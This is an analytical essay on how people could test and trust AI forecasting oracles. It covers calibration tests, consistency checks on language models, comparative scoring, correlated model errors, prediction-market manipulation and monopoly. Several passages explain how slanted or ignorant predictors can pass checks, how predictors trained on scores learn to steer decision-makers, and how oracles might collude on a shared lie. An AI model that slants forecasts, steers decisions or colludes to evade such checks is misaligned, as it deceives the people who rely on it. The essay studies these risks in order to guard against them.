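In the basic set-up, a forecaster announces the probability of an event each day before it either happens or doesn't. A tester eventually passes or fails the forecaster based on the forecasts and outcomes. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) traces the calibration test to Dawid, who proposed it in 1982 and showed that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass it in the long run.

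Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass a calibration test on every possible sequence of outcomes by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The randomness is essential. Without it, an opponent who controls the weather and can work out today's forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecaster would be badly calibrated forever. If the forecaster picks each forecast at random, the opponent may know the odds of each possible forecast but can't know which one will be picked today.

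One way to prove the result is to treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, whom game theorists call Nature. If the number of days is fixed and the forecaster can use only whole percentages, each side has finitely many strategies. The forecaster tries to keep the calibration error small, while Nature tries to make it large.

1. Suppose Nature has to reveal its plan first, including the odds of anything it decides at random. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain each day and announce it. Over enough days, the error will be small.
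2. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers two-player games with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a player loses nothing by having to reveal a plan first, provided the plan can include random choices.
3. So the forecaster can also go first. There must be a randomised plan that keeps the expected error just as small whatever Nature does. The plan requires no knowledge of the weather, because it works for all weather.

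Sandroni (2003) extended this reasoning to tests other than calibration. Suppose a true expert would pass a test over a fixed period with at least 95% probability, whatever process generates the outcomes. A forecaster who knew the process could pass with that probability by announcing the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know the process therefore has a randomised plan that passes with at least 95% probability on every sequence. A stricter test doesn't help if true experts are still guaranteed to pass with high probability, because an impostor can exploit that guarantee. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) call the result "striking" in their review of this literature in *On comparison of expert*.

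Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) studied tests with no fixed end date. An ignorant forecaster can also pass these if the tester decides whom to fail based only on the forecasts made so far. The tests that avoid this problem also use predictions about situations that have not yet arisen, which the forecaster must commit to in advance.

These results hold only if the tester rules out no process beforehand and tests one forecaster alone. The forecaster must also know the test, see past outcomes, and be able to draw forecasts at random and carry out calculations of any length.

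They also don't mean that an ignorant forecaster can get a good Brier score on every sequence. If the events are tosses of a fair coin, no forecast has an expected score below 0.25, so an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee a better one. If an oracle scores 0.08 on a large set of difficult questions, the public would be right to conclude that it almost certainly has real information. But passing a calibration test wouldn't show that the published probabilities were the best the controller had, or even that they depended on any knowledge of the subject.

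### Replies to the impossibility results

Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe attempts to make single forecasters testable by changing the assumptions. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, and separately Pomatto, require the test to be fair to a genuine expert only if events follow one of a limited set of processes. An impostor then can't rely on the tester to treat every process as possible. But a genuine expert may fail if the real process is outside that set, and it is hard to see who could draw up a trustworthy set for wars or bank runs.

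Fortnow and Vohra (2009) limit the impostor's computing power instead. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a plan exists, but the forecaster still has to find it, and over 300 days there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can reliably fool only by solving problems believed to be computationally very hard. This defence works for that test, probably even against a company with enormous data centres. It doesn't work for ordinary calibration tests, which simple algorithms can fool, and it doesn't stop a controller who has the right forecast from publishing a different one.

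Another reply is Feinberg and Stewart's result that any forecaster who doesn't randomise will be calibrated only on a set of sequences that is "small" in the topological sense (a countable union of nowhere dense sets). Such a set can still have probability one. For example, the sequences of coin tosses in which heads come up half the time in the long run form such a set, yet a fair coin will almost surely produce one of them.

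Feinberg and Stewart mainly propose testing two or more forecasters against each other, which is impossible if only one remains. Kavaler and Smorodinsky raise a practical problem with testing a single expert that would be acute in that situation. A tester who rejects the only expert available still needs forecasts, and may have only intuition to fall back on.

### Checking answers against each other

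People can sometimes find mistakes in forecasts without waiting for outcomes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also assign Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

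Fluri and colleagues tried four checks of this kind on the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using 380 forecasting questions and variants of them. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong. For a question and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
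|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sporting record or running total move only one way over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations that appeared when questions were reworded. Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove such mistakes. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, even though the positions were equivalent under the rules of chess.

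Paleka and colleagues turned the idea into a common measure for ten checks. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. At those odds, a trader could sell a ticket on each party for 60 cents, promising to pay a dollar if that party won. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. A larger guaranteed profit means a more serious inconsistency. They counted a check as failed if the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving the two parties a combined 110% chance. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of its checks on opposite events, which were built from questions on forecasting platforms.

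The more consistent forecasters were also generally more accurate. On the platform questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. But the check on opposite events had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles, so the relationship varies with the check and the data. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it exists partly because better models do better at both tasks. They released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which people can use without waiting for the outcomes.

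Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's return would fall in a given range. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the forecasts. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to about 20 cents for the least consistent.

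Andrews and Sarkar studied the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, in more detail. Its answers became significantly less consistent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. When they gave it all 14 questions about a stock at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. They also asked it about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and its answers allowed guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. These checks don't require waiting for the outcomes, so they can test answers to some of the long-range questions that a track record cannot yet cover.

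### Why a consistent answer can still be slanted

A predictor's answers are consistent if some probability distribution fits them all, even if it isn't the honest one. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes three of their ten consistency checks.

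Suppose an honest oracle would put the chance of a war at 2% within one year and 20% within ten. An arms manufacturer that controls the oracle leaves the one-year forecast unchanged and raises the ten-year forecast to 60%. The two forecasts are still consistent, because the ten-year chance only has to be at least as high as the one-year chance. If someone asks about the chance of war in the nine years after a peaceful first year, the oracle has to answer about 59% instead of 18% to stay consistent. It will be years before anyone has much evidence against that answer.

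The checks make slanting harder when related questions resolve soon, because a controller who wants to stay consistent has to slant those too, and their outcomes may expose the slant. For example, a controller who raises the forecast chance that a party will govern without interruption for the next ten years must also give it a good chance at the next election. The weaker the logical link between the questions, the less protection this provides.

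Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might help to detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. The assumption is plausible for a person who has to invent each lie separately. It would also apply to a crude slant, such as adding ten points whenever a question names a certain bank, because auditors could describe the bank without naming it and compare the answers. But models currently contradict themselves so often that a contradiction is poor evidence of anyone's intentions.

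Software can also repair the contradictions. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to read a set of related forecasts, with the reasoning behind each, and reconcile them. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, and the average Brier score improved by 9.3%. But when they had a language model revise the forecasts without special training, the results were perfectly consistent and their Brier score was 4% worse than the originals'. So making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. A controller could presumably use similar software to adjust related forecasts to match the one it wanted people to believe.

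Developers are also beginning to train models for consistency, which may make consistency less informative. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using a bounded form of the Dutch-book measure as a training objective. Paleka and colleagues had warned that a model could learn to satisfy such a measure without forecasting better. When they adjusted a model's answers to pass particular checks, neither its accuracy nor its performance on other checks reliably improved. Training a model to forecast doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced the overall guaranteed profit by 15%, but the model's forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent.

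Forecasts that change events are also harder to check. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for predictions with several fixed points, such as 5% and 99% in the bank example. A controller could build a consistent set of answers around either number.

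## Checking one predictor against others

A second predictor would give people something to compare the oracle's answers with. Suppose the arms manufacturer's oracle puts the chance of war within ten years at 60%, and a rival puts it at 20%. People can tell immediately that at least one forecast is wrong, though not which one. The disagreement gives a parliament a reason to ask questions before it pays for the weapons.

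If only one predictor is left, people lose this warning. They also lose the chance to average several forecasts, which cancels out some of the errors if the forecasters err independently. And they lose some much stronger tests, because a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can pass many tests when examined alone, but would find this far harder when examined alongside someone who knows the subject.

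### Calibration against a rival

Feinberg and Stewart call their test cross-calibration. Each day, the forecasters simultaneously announce their own narrow ranges for the chance of some event. The tester then groups the days by the combination of announcements, so all the days on which A said about 40% and B said about 30% go into one group. A forecaster passes only if, in every group that keeps growing, the long-run frequency of the event falls within the range that forecaster announced.

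The event can't happen on both 40% and 30% of the same set of days. If A and B keep disagreeing in this way, at least one of them must fail.

This would expose the controller who published 55% for both banks and football matches so that the errors cancelled out. An honest rival would publish 50% for the banks and 60% for the matches. Grouping the controller's 55% forecasts by the rival's forecasts would separate the banks from the matches and show that the controller is five percentage points off in each group. The auditor doesn't need to suspect the banks beforehand, but needs as many resolved forecasts as if they had.

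Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass with probability one, whatever the others do. A forecaster who doesn't know them, tested alongside one who does, will fail with probability one for all but a small set of the processes that could be generating the events. This is because two forecasters can both pass only if, from some day onwards, their ranges always coincide or touch. An ignorant forecaster would have to keep matching the expert forever, and any one way of guessing does this for only a small set of the possible processes. "Small" has the same topological meaning as before, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that an ignorant forecaster passes by luck.

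A stricter version of the test, in which neighbouring ranges don't share an endpoint, helps even if none of the forecasters knows anything. Two ignorant forecasters who randomise independently can't both pass it, except on a small set of outcome sequences. But a real expert may also fail. If the daily chance of rain rises towards 10% without reaching it, the expert will correctly say "below 10%" every day, while the long-run frequency of rain will be 10%, which belongs to the next range.

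This result depends on false experts randomising independently. Feinberg and Stewart note that false experts who coordinate their random choices can act as one and pass together, and leave open whether a tester could pay forecasters enough to stop them colluding. A company that owned two supposedly competing oracles could easily coordinate them.

Cross-calibration also does little against rare lies. The tester ignores any pile that stops growing, so a controller could lie about ten banks, tell the truth from then on and still pass. If the probability scale is divided into ten equal ranges, the tester also wouldn't notice if the controller moved a forecast from 51% to 59%, because both fall in the same range.

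### Which of two forecasters should people believe?

Most users with two conflicting forecasts want to know which to act on and don't need to know whether either forecaster is a true expert. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed comparing the forecasters' likelihoods. A forecaster's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened.

Suppose A gives a 70% chance of rain every day and B gives 50%, and it rains on seven days out of ten. A's likelihood is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. B's is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. The ratio is 2.3 to 1 in A's favour, which isn't much. But if it rains on 70 days out of 100, the ratio is about 3,700 to 1.

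Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test picks the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what actually happened. They showed that if one forecaster knows the true process, the test will probably pick that forecaster unless the other's forecasts were close to the truth on all but a limited number of days. That limit doesn't depend on the uninformed forecaster's strategy, whereas cross-calibration may take any finite length of time. But Feinberg and Stewart point out that a purely comparative test can't catch forecasters who are all gaming it together.

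Picking an outright winner at 2.3 to 1 seems hasty. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, instead gave each forecaster a rank between 0 and 1. If f and g are the two likelihoods, the first forecaster's rank is

f / (f + g).

In the rain example, A has a rank of 0.69 after ten days and more than 0.999 after a hundred. Kavaler and Smorodinsky derived this formula from three requirements. First, the ranks may depend only on the forecasts and outcomes, not on who made the forecasts. Second, a forecaster who is right must rarely end up ranked far below a rival. For instance, it may have at most one chance in nine of finishing with a rank below 0.1. Picking the outright winner breaks this requirement. Third, if a forecaster gives some set of outcomes a sufficiently higher probability than its rival does, it must have some chance of coming out ahead when one of those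 outcomes occurs. They proved that any ranking that meets all three requirements ends up, with probability one, agreeing with theirs.

This would expose a large slant faster than a small one. If the honest forecast is 50% and the controller publishes 55%, it typically takes about 600 resolved questions for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of an honest rival. If the honest forecast is 20% and the controller publishes 60%, it typically takes about nine.

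The ranking shows only which forecaster is better. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says the chance of rain is 60% while another always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the one who says 60% ranks higher.

This is a serious limitation if the oracle is much better informed than its rivals. Suppose half of all questions have a true probability of 90% and the other half 10%. The oracle can distinguish the two groups, but its controller adds five points to every forecast. An honest rival can't distinguish them, so it always forecasts 50%. After only ten questions, the odds will typically be more than 30 to 1 in favour of the slanted oracle. People would be right to prefer it, since its forecasts are much closer to the truth. Comparing the two reveals little about the controller's honesty unless the rival is nearly as good as the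 oracle.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Cross-calibration and likelihood ratios evaluate predictors after outcomes are known. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) instead tries to remove a predictor's incentive to steer events.

In Hudson's setting, a decision-maker asks what would happen under each of several actions and takes the one with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably keep a single predictor honest in this situation. In their example, which Hudson repeats, action X would produce the result the decision-maker wants with probability 50%, and action Y with probability 25%. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

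If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes X, and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. If it claims that X has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes Y, and the predictor's expected score improves to −0.562. Lying raises the expected score because the result of Y is less uncertain and the false forecast about X goes untested.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

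Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − [sum of s(pⱼ) over all the other predictors j] / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of predictors, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action the decision-maker took, and s is any ordinary proper score that treats all outcomes alike. The scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the decision-maker towards an easier question, all the honest predictors' raw scores rise equally, and the gain cancels out.

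The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreements. In the simplest version, it uses the most favourable forecast it has received for each action. Suppose one of two predictors gives X a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%. The decision-maker still takes X, and the liar's expected score is −0.916 against its rival's −0.693, a net loss of 0.223. If the liar instead gave Y an inflated 60% chance, the decision-maker would take Y, but the liar's expected score would be −0.815 against −0.562, a net loss of 0.253.

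Hudson proved that whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker chooses the action it would have chosen with full knowledge and gets an honest forecast for that action. Forecasts for the rejected actions may still be wrong. The decision-maker can sometimes reward honesty about those too by choosing at random among the actions it finds acceptable. Hudson also proved that a symmetric scoring rule must be zero-sum to achieve this result, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. The method can handle long lists of options because the decision-maker can keep halving the list, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand policies.

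The experiments were small simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences acted on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors in a way that rewarded steering. Without the joint score, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the joint score, accuracy increased on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Training two slightly different versions of the same model against each other removed this behaviour faster and more completely than just taking away the reward for it.

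Those results show that the mechanism can work when the predictors care only about their scores, but a controller usually cares about something else. The controller with shares in one of the two bridge contractors, for example, wants that contractor hired. If the government goes by the most favourable forecast and a rival predictor honestly gives the other contractor a 70% chance, the controller gains nothing by forecasting a lower chance for that contractor. It could still get its own contractor hired by forecasting a 90% chance instead of the true 60%. Joint scoring doesn't prevent this lie, but people can check the forecast because the contractor actually builds the bridge, and over many contracts the late openings would count against the controller.

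Hudson also assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities and treats the others' forecasts as fixed. If both predictors agree to report a 20% chance for X, the decision-maker takes Y and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. An independent predictor would have an incentive to break the agreement, since going back to 50% would raise its score to 0.223, but a predictor with the same owner as its rival would not.

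### Would several oracles agree on the truth?

*Thinking Inside the Box* considered guarding against an oracle with aims of its own by putting the same question to several oracles of different designs that couldn't communicate. Their answers would naturally converge on the truth, because there are many possible lies but only one true answer. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, a choice that people can converge on without talking to each other because it stands out.

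This check could fail because very capable oracles might be able to work out each other's designs and settle on the same lie without communicating. Keeping the oracles apart also would not protect against a cartel of their owners, who can talk to each other.

Oracles can also agree on a wrong answer without anyone lying. Language models learn from much the same text, so if that text is wrong about something, they may all be wrong about it too.

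### Do AI predictors make the same mistakes?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this with three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. The models saw only each question's title and background.

Some of the models had probably read about the outcomes in training. To limit this problem, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. This filter is crude because it misses outcomes that leaked to only one or two of the models.

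| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions after removing likely leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 |

Spiro then calculated each model's error on each question, which is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. With the likely leaks removed, the average was 0.78.

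If k forecasters have equally large errors, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasters. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, so consulting all three is only a little better than consulting one. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, but that is the upper limit (1/0.77) approached as more such models are added.

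This correlation makes averaging the models less useful, but it is weaker evidence that they share mistaken beliefs, because the same outcome goes into every model's error. If two people forecast coin tosses by each picking a random number between 0 and 1, they would share no beliefs about the tosses, yet their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. If both always gave the correct probability of 0.5, the correlation would be 1. Spiro compares the models' figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures came from similar questions and the same definition of error. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

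The models in this study were also much less accurate than today's AI forecasters. Better accuracy could raise the correlation even if the models became more independent, since perfect forecasters would give identical forecasts and so have identical errors. Many recent systems stay close to the market price when they are given it, so their agreement may only mean that they used the same price.

In the other two studies, Spiro looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters. One used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' later forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but also towards the true outcomes. After Spiro accounted for this, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, which was not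 statistically significant (p = 0.36).

That result can't rule out an influence. If the real effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but the usual calculation gives about 1,300. More fundamentally, nobody could have consulted these models in early 2023, because they didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

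The remaining study compared biases across five subjects, such as health and technology. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate in the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87), but afterwards it didn't (−0.28). Spiro interprets this to mean that the models learned their biases from human writing and might now make those biases harder to change by confirming them. With five subjects and only 60 questions in the later period, the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

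Correlated errors may even help expose a controller's deliberate slant. If honest models usually give similar answers, a model that departs from the others whenever a question concerns a certain bank will stand out. The comparison would fail if all the models shared the slant. That could happen if a company slanted a general-purpose model on which its supposed rivals had built their forecasters, or if the rivals trained on the oracle's answers.

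### Prediction markets as an outside check

A prediction market seems to offer the independence that AI models may lack, because anyone who spots a slanted price can profit by betting against it. If an event has a true chance of 50% and a controller has pushed the price up to 55 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen costs 45 cents and is worth 50 cents on average.

Researchers can test whether traders correct such prices. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets on Manifold, where users trade in a play currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups, then pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group, pushed it down by five points in another and left the third alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of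 the currency to move, so each push cost at most two dollars.

The bets created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups. If traders had corrected the prices, the gap would have closed. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Earlier research had suggested that such effects disappear quickly. For instance, in a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled large bets at racetracks, and their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

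Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders learn from prices. A trader who thought an event had a 50% chance and then sees the market at 55% may conclude that other people know something. Traders also gain less from correcting a price as it nears its old level, which would explain why most of the recovery came in the first week.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average. After a week, markets with at least the median number of traders had reversed 33% of the initial price change, and the others 17%, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The effect shrank substantially over six days but did not disappear.

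Moving a large market such as Polymarket, which handled about $7 billion in trades in 2024, would cost far more. Rasooly and Rozzi did not test a market that large, but their model implies that a price shift of the same size might last longer there, because traders would need more money to undo it and might take an expensive bet as a sign of inside knowledge. A rich controller could probably afford the bet if an election or a bank were at stake.

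A controller could therefore make a thin market appear to confirm a slanted forecast. It would publish a forecast of 55%, spend a few dollars to move the market price from 50 to 55 cents, and cite the agreement as support.

The oracle might not need to place a bet to move the market. In the Manifold experiment, markets recovered faster if the same question was also on Metaculus, where traders could look up another forecast. After a week, these markets had undone 47% of the push, compared with 23% for the others. The difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.096), but it makes sense that traders would correct a price more confidently if they had an outside forecast to compare it with. If that forecast came from a trusted oracle, traders would pull the price towards it even if the controller had slanted it, so the market could correct distortions from anyone except the oracle.

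Markets are also likely to be weakest on the long-range questions for which a track record is least useful. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would run beyond 2025, partly because they thought very long markets might be easier to manipulate. The expected profit on the 45-cent ticket is five cents, or about 11%, which is excellent if the question resolves next month. Over ten years it is about 1% a year, so a trader who was sure that the price was wrong might still earn more from a savings account than from correcting it.

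## How prediction could be monopolised

Checks that compare one predictor with another don't work if the controller owns every predictor, or if nobody uses the others. Premise 4 of the argument is that the controller can make its oracle the only predictor of its kind, or keep it the only one. The controller would then have an epistemic monopoly, meaning that most people have no practical alternative to one source on an important class of questions. A company that answers nine in ten questions about the economy doesn't have one if its users can quickly switch to an equally good rival, while a company with fewer users might have one if its rivals are expensive, obscure or hard to judge.

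A controller could monopolise prediction through market dominance, where rivals can publish freely but hardly anyone reads them. It could also have a secret lead, with a far better predictor than outsiders realise, while the public sees roughly equal competitors. Under legal exclusivity, only one body may publish forecasts of a certain kind. A controller could also actively suppress its rivals, for example by buying them, cutting off their data, pushing them down search results or fining them.

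A better product can end market dominance, and a parliament can repeal an exclusive right. But outsiders can't do much about a secret lead, because they don't know it exists.

### Why one predictor might win the market

Large fixed costs favour the biggest supplier. Suppose an oracle costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, and its owner wants to recover the training cost within a year. If the owner sells 100 billion answers in that year, it needs to charge two cents for each. A rival that sells one billion answers from an equally good oracle needs to charge $1.01. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than several could.

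Today's AI forecasters mostly avoid this cost by building on other companies' general-purpose models, as Jeffrey Liang did for his cup-winning bot. But those companies could raise their prices, refuse access or start selling their own forecasts. Forecasters that rely on the same supplier may also make the same mistakes.

Private data could give one company a lead that others can't buy. A payments company, for example, might see restaurants losing customers weeks before a statistical office reports it. More data of the same kind helps less and less, since quadrupling the number of records only halves the sampling error. So a rival with half as many payment records would not be far behind, though one with none might be.

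The oracle would also learn from the questions people ask it. If thousands of a bank's customers ask on the same morning whether their savings are safe, the oracle has early evidence of a bank run. The most popular oracle would get the most evidence like this, which would make it more accurate and so more popular. It would learn less if people spread their questions over several oracles.

Newcomers also lack a reputation. An honest newcomer may need hundreds of resolved questions to prove itself better than an incumbent that slants its forecasts slightly. If those questions take ten years to resolve, money can't shorten the wait. Liang's win shows that a newcomer can build a reputation on short-range questions within one season. On long-range questions, even the incumbent has no record yet, so people would probably trust whichever predictor was already famous for its short-range forecasts.

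Human forecasters might disappear without anyone attacking them. If AI forecasts stay far cheaper than human ones, fewer people will be able to make a living from forecasting. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) lists "oracle-style centralization of knowledge" and the loss of human skills among the risks of carelessly delegating thinking to AI, but doesn't measure either. If people did lose the skill of forecasting, nobody could quickly rebuild an independent profession after the oracle proved untrustworthy.

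Control over the record of past forecasts could become concentrated too. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect that AI agents may serve as both forecasters and archivists, and that the archivists would influence which records stay accessible. A company that ran both could make its own wrong forecasts hard to find.

A monopoly on prediction is harder to profit from when the forecasts are public, because anyone can repeat them. A rival that copied the oracle's forecasts would be as accurate as the oracle but would also reproduce any slant, so copying threatens the controller's income more than its influence over what people believe.

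### Measuring dominance by its effects

Competition authorities usually define a market and then look at prices and market shares. This approach is hard to apply to an oracle that is free and answers questions about everything. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed measuring a company's power by how much it can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that an investigator can apply the measure to any outcome, not only prices, without understanding how the market works internally.

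Let z(u) describe what person u does now, and let z_f(u) describe what u would do if the company took some other action f. For each available action, average the expected distance between the two over all N people. Performative power is the largest such average (strictly, the supremum):

P = sup over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors, and let z be 1 for a depositor who withdraws everything today and 0 for one who doesn't. If the oracle publishes a 5% chance of failure, 20 depositors withdraw, and if it publishes 99%, those 20 and another 600 withdraw. The average change in z is 600/1,000, so the oracle's performative power over withdrawals is at least 0.6. An investigator can get such a lower bound by measuring the effect of just one action.

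Competition reduces this power. In one model by Hardt and colleagues, people divide themselves equally among C similar companies, and each company has 1/C of the power a monopolist would have. If half of the depositors followed a second oracle, the first would have a power of 0.3, assuming depositors didn't also copy each other. If the companies collude, together they have the monopolist's full power. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one reason companies might collude.

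Another of their models concerns people who change something about themselves to get a favourable decision, such as applicants for a loan. Nobody spends more on this than the decision is worth to them. If a loan from one bank is worth $500 to an applicant and the best alternative is worth $450, the applicant will spend at most $50 on meeting the bank's requirements. This gives the bound

P ≤ 2LΔγ,

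where Δγ is the extra value of the company's service over the best alternative, here $50, and L is the largest change people can make per dollar. If the alternative is just as good, Δγ is zero and so is the company's power. Hardt and colleagues also show that two companies with interchangeable services can be enough to reduce the power of both to zero, provided that neither will operate at a loss and people always choose the better offer. The result resembles a classic one in economics, in which two sellers of the same product undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

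That suggests a single good rival could be enough to prevent a monopoly. But borrowers can compare two loan offers, whereas users of two oracles can't tell which has the better forecast for 2046. Users stay with an oracle because of the extra value they believe it has, so a slanted oracle could keep them if they didn't know that an honest rival was better.

In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people towards more predictable behaviour can reduce a company's average error by at most an amount proportional to its performative power. A small predictor therefore gains almost nothing from steering, but a dominant one might gain a lot, and its better score would attract still more users.

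### How much power does a search engine have?

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a lower bound on performative power in online search. They built a browser extension that randomly chose, for each new search, between the normal results page and one of several altered versions, which might swap two results or hide advertisements. The changes took about 40 milliseconds and were made before the user saw the page. Early testers gave no sign of noticing them.

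Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The top result normally got 43% of the clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%, and when the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half of its clicks. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average.

The experiment imitated a real case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had pushed rival services down the results, often by several places, and had shown its own in eye-catching boxes. In the experiment, the top result lost 53% of its clicks when it dropped one place and the page also showed such a box, and 66% when the page showed advertisements as well. These two figures come from the roughly 3% of clicks made on pages with a shopping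 box, so they are less certain than the others.

A company that owned both a popular AI assistant and a predictor could treat rival forecasters the same way. It wouldn't need to ban them or say anything false about them. The European Court of Justice upheld the fine only in 2024, seven years after the Commission's decision, and a small forecasting company might not survive that long.

However, the experiment measured clicks rather than beliefs, and the participants were people whom the researchers knew or had contacted personally. The design also assumes that a change to one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next. Some users would probably start scrolling further, or leave, if a search engine buried good results for years, but the experiment can't show this. The Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after one week because the altered results were noticeably worse.

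### Does anyone have a lasting lead?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that no company is pulling away in AI generally. A company that did would be a natural candidate to monopolise prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

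These figures are for individual models. A company that replaces its own leading model with a better one keeps its lead, so a company's lead may last longer than a model's. Even if the lead keeps passing between a few large companies, those companies could together have a great deal of power.

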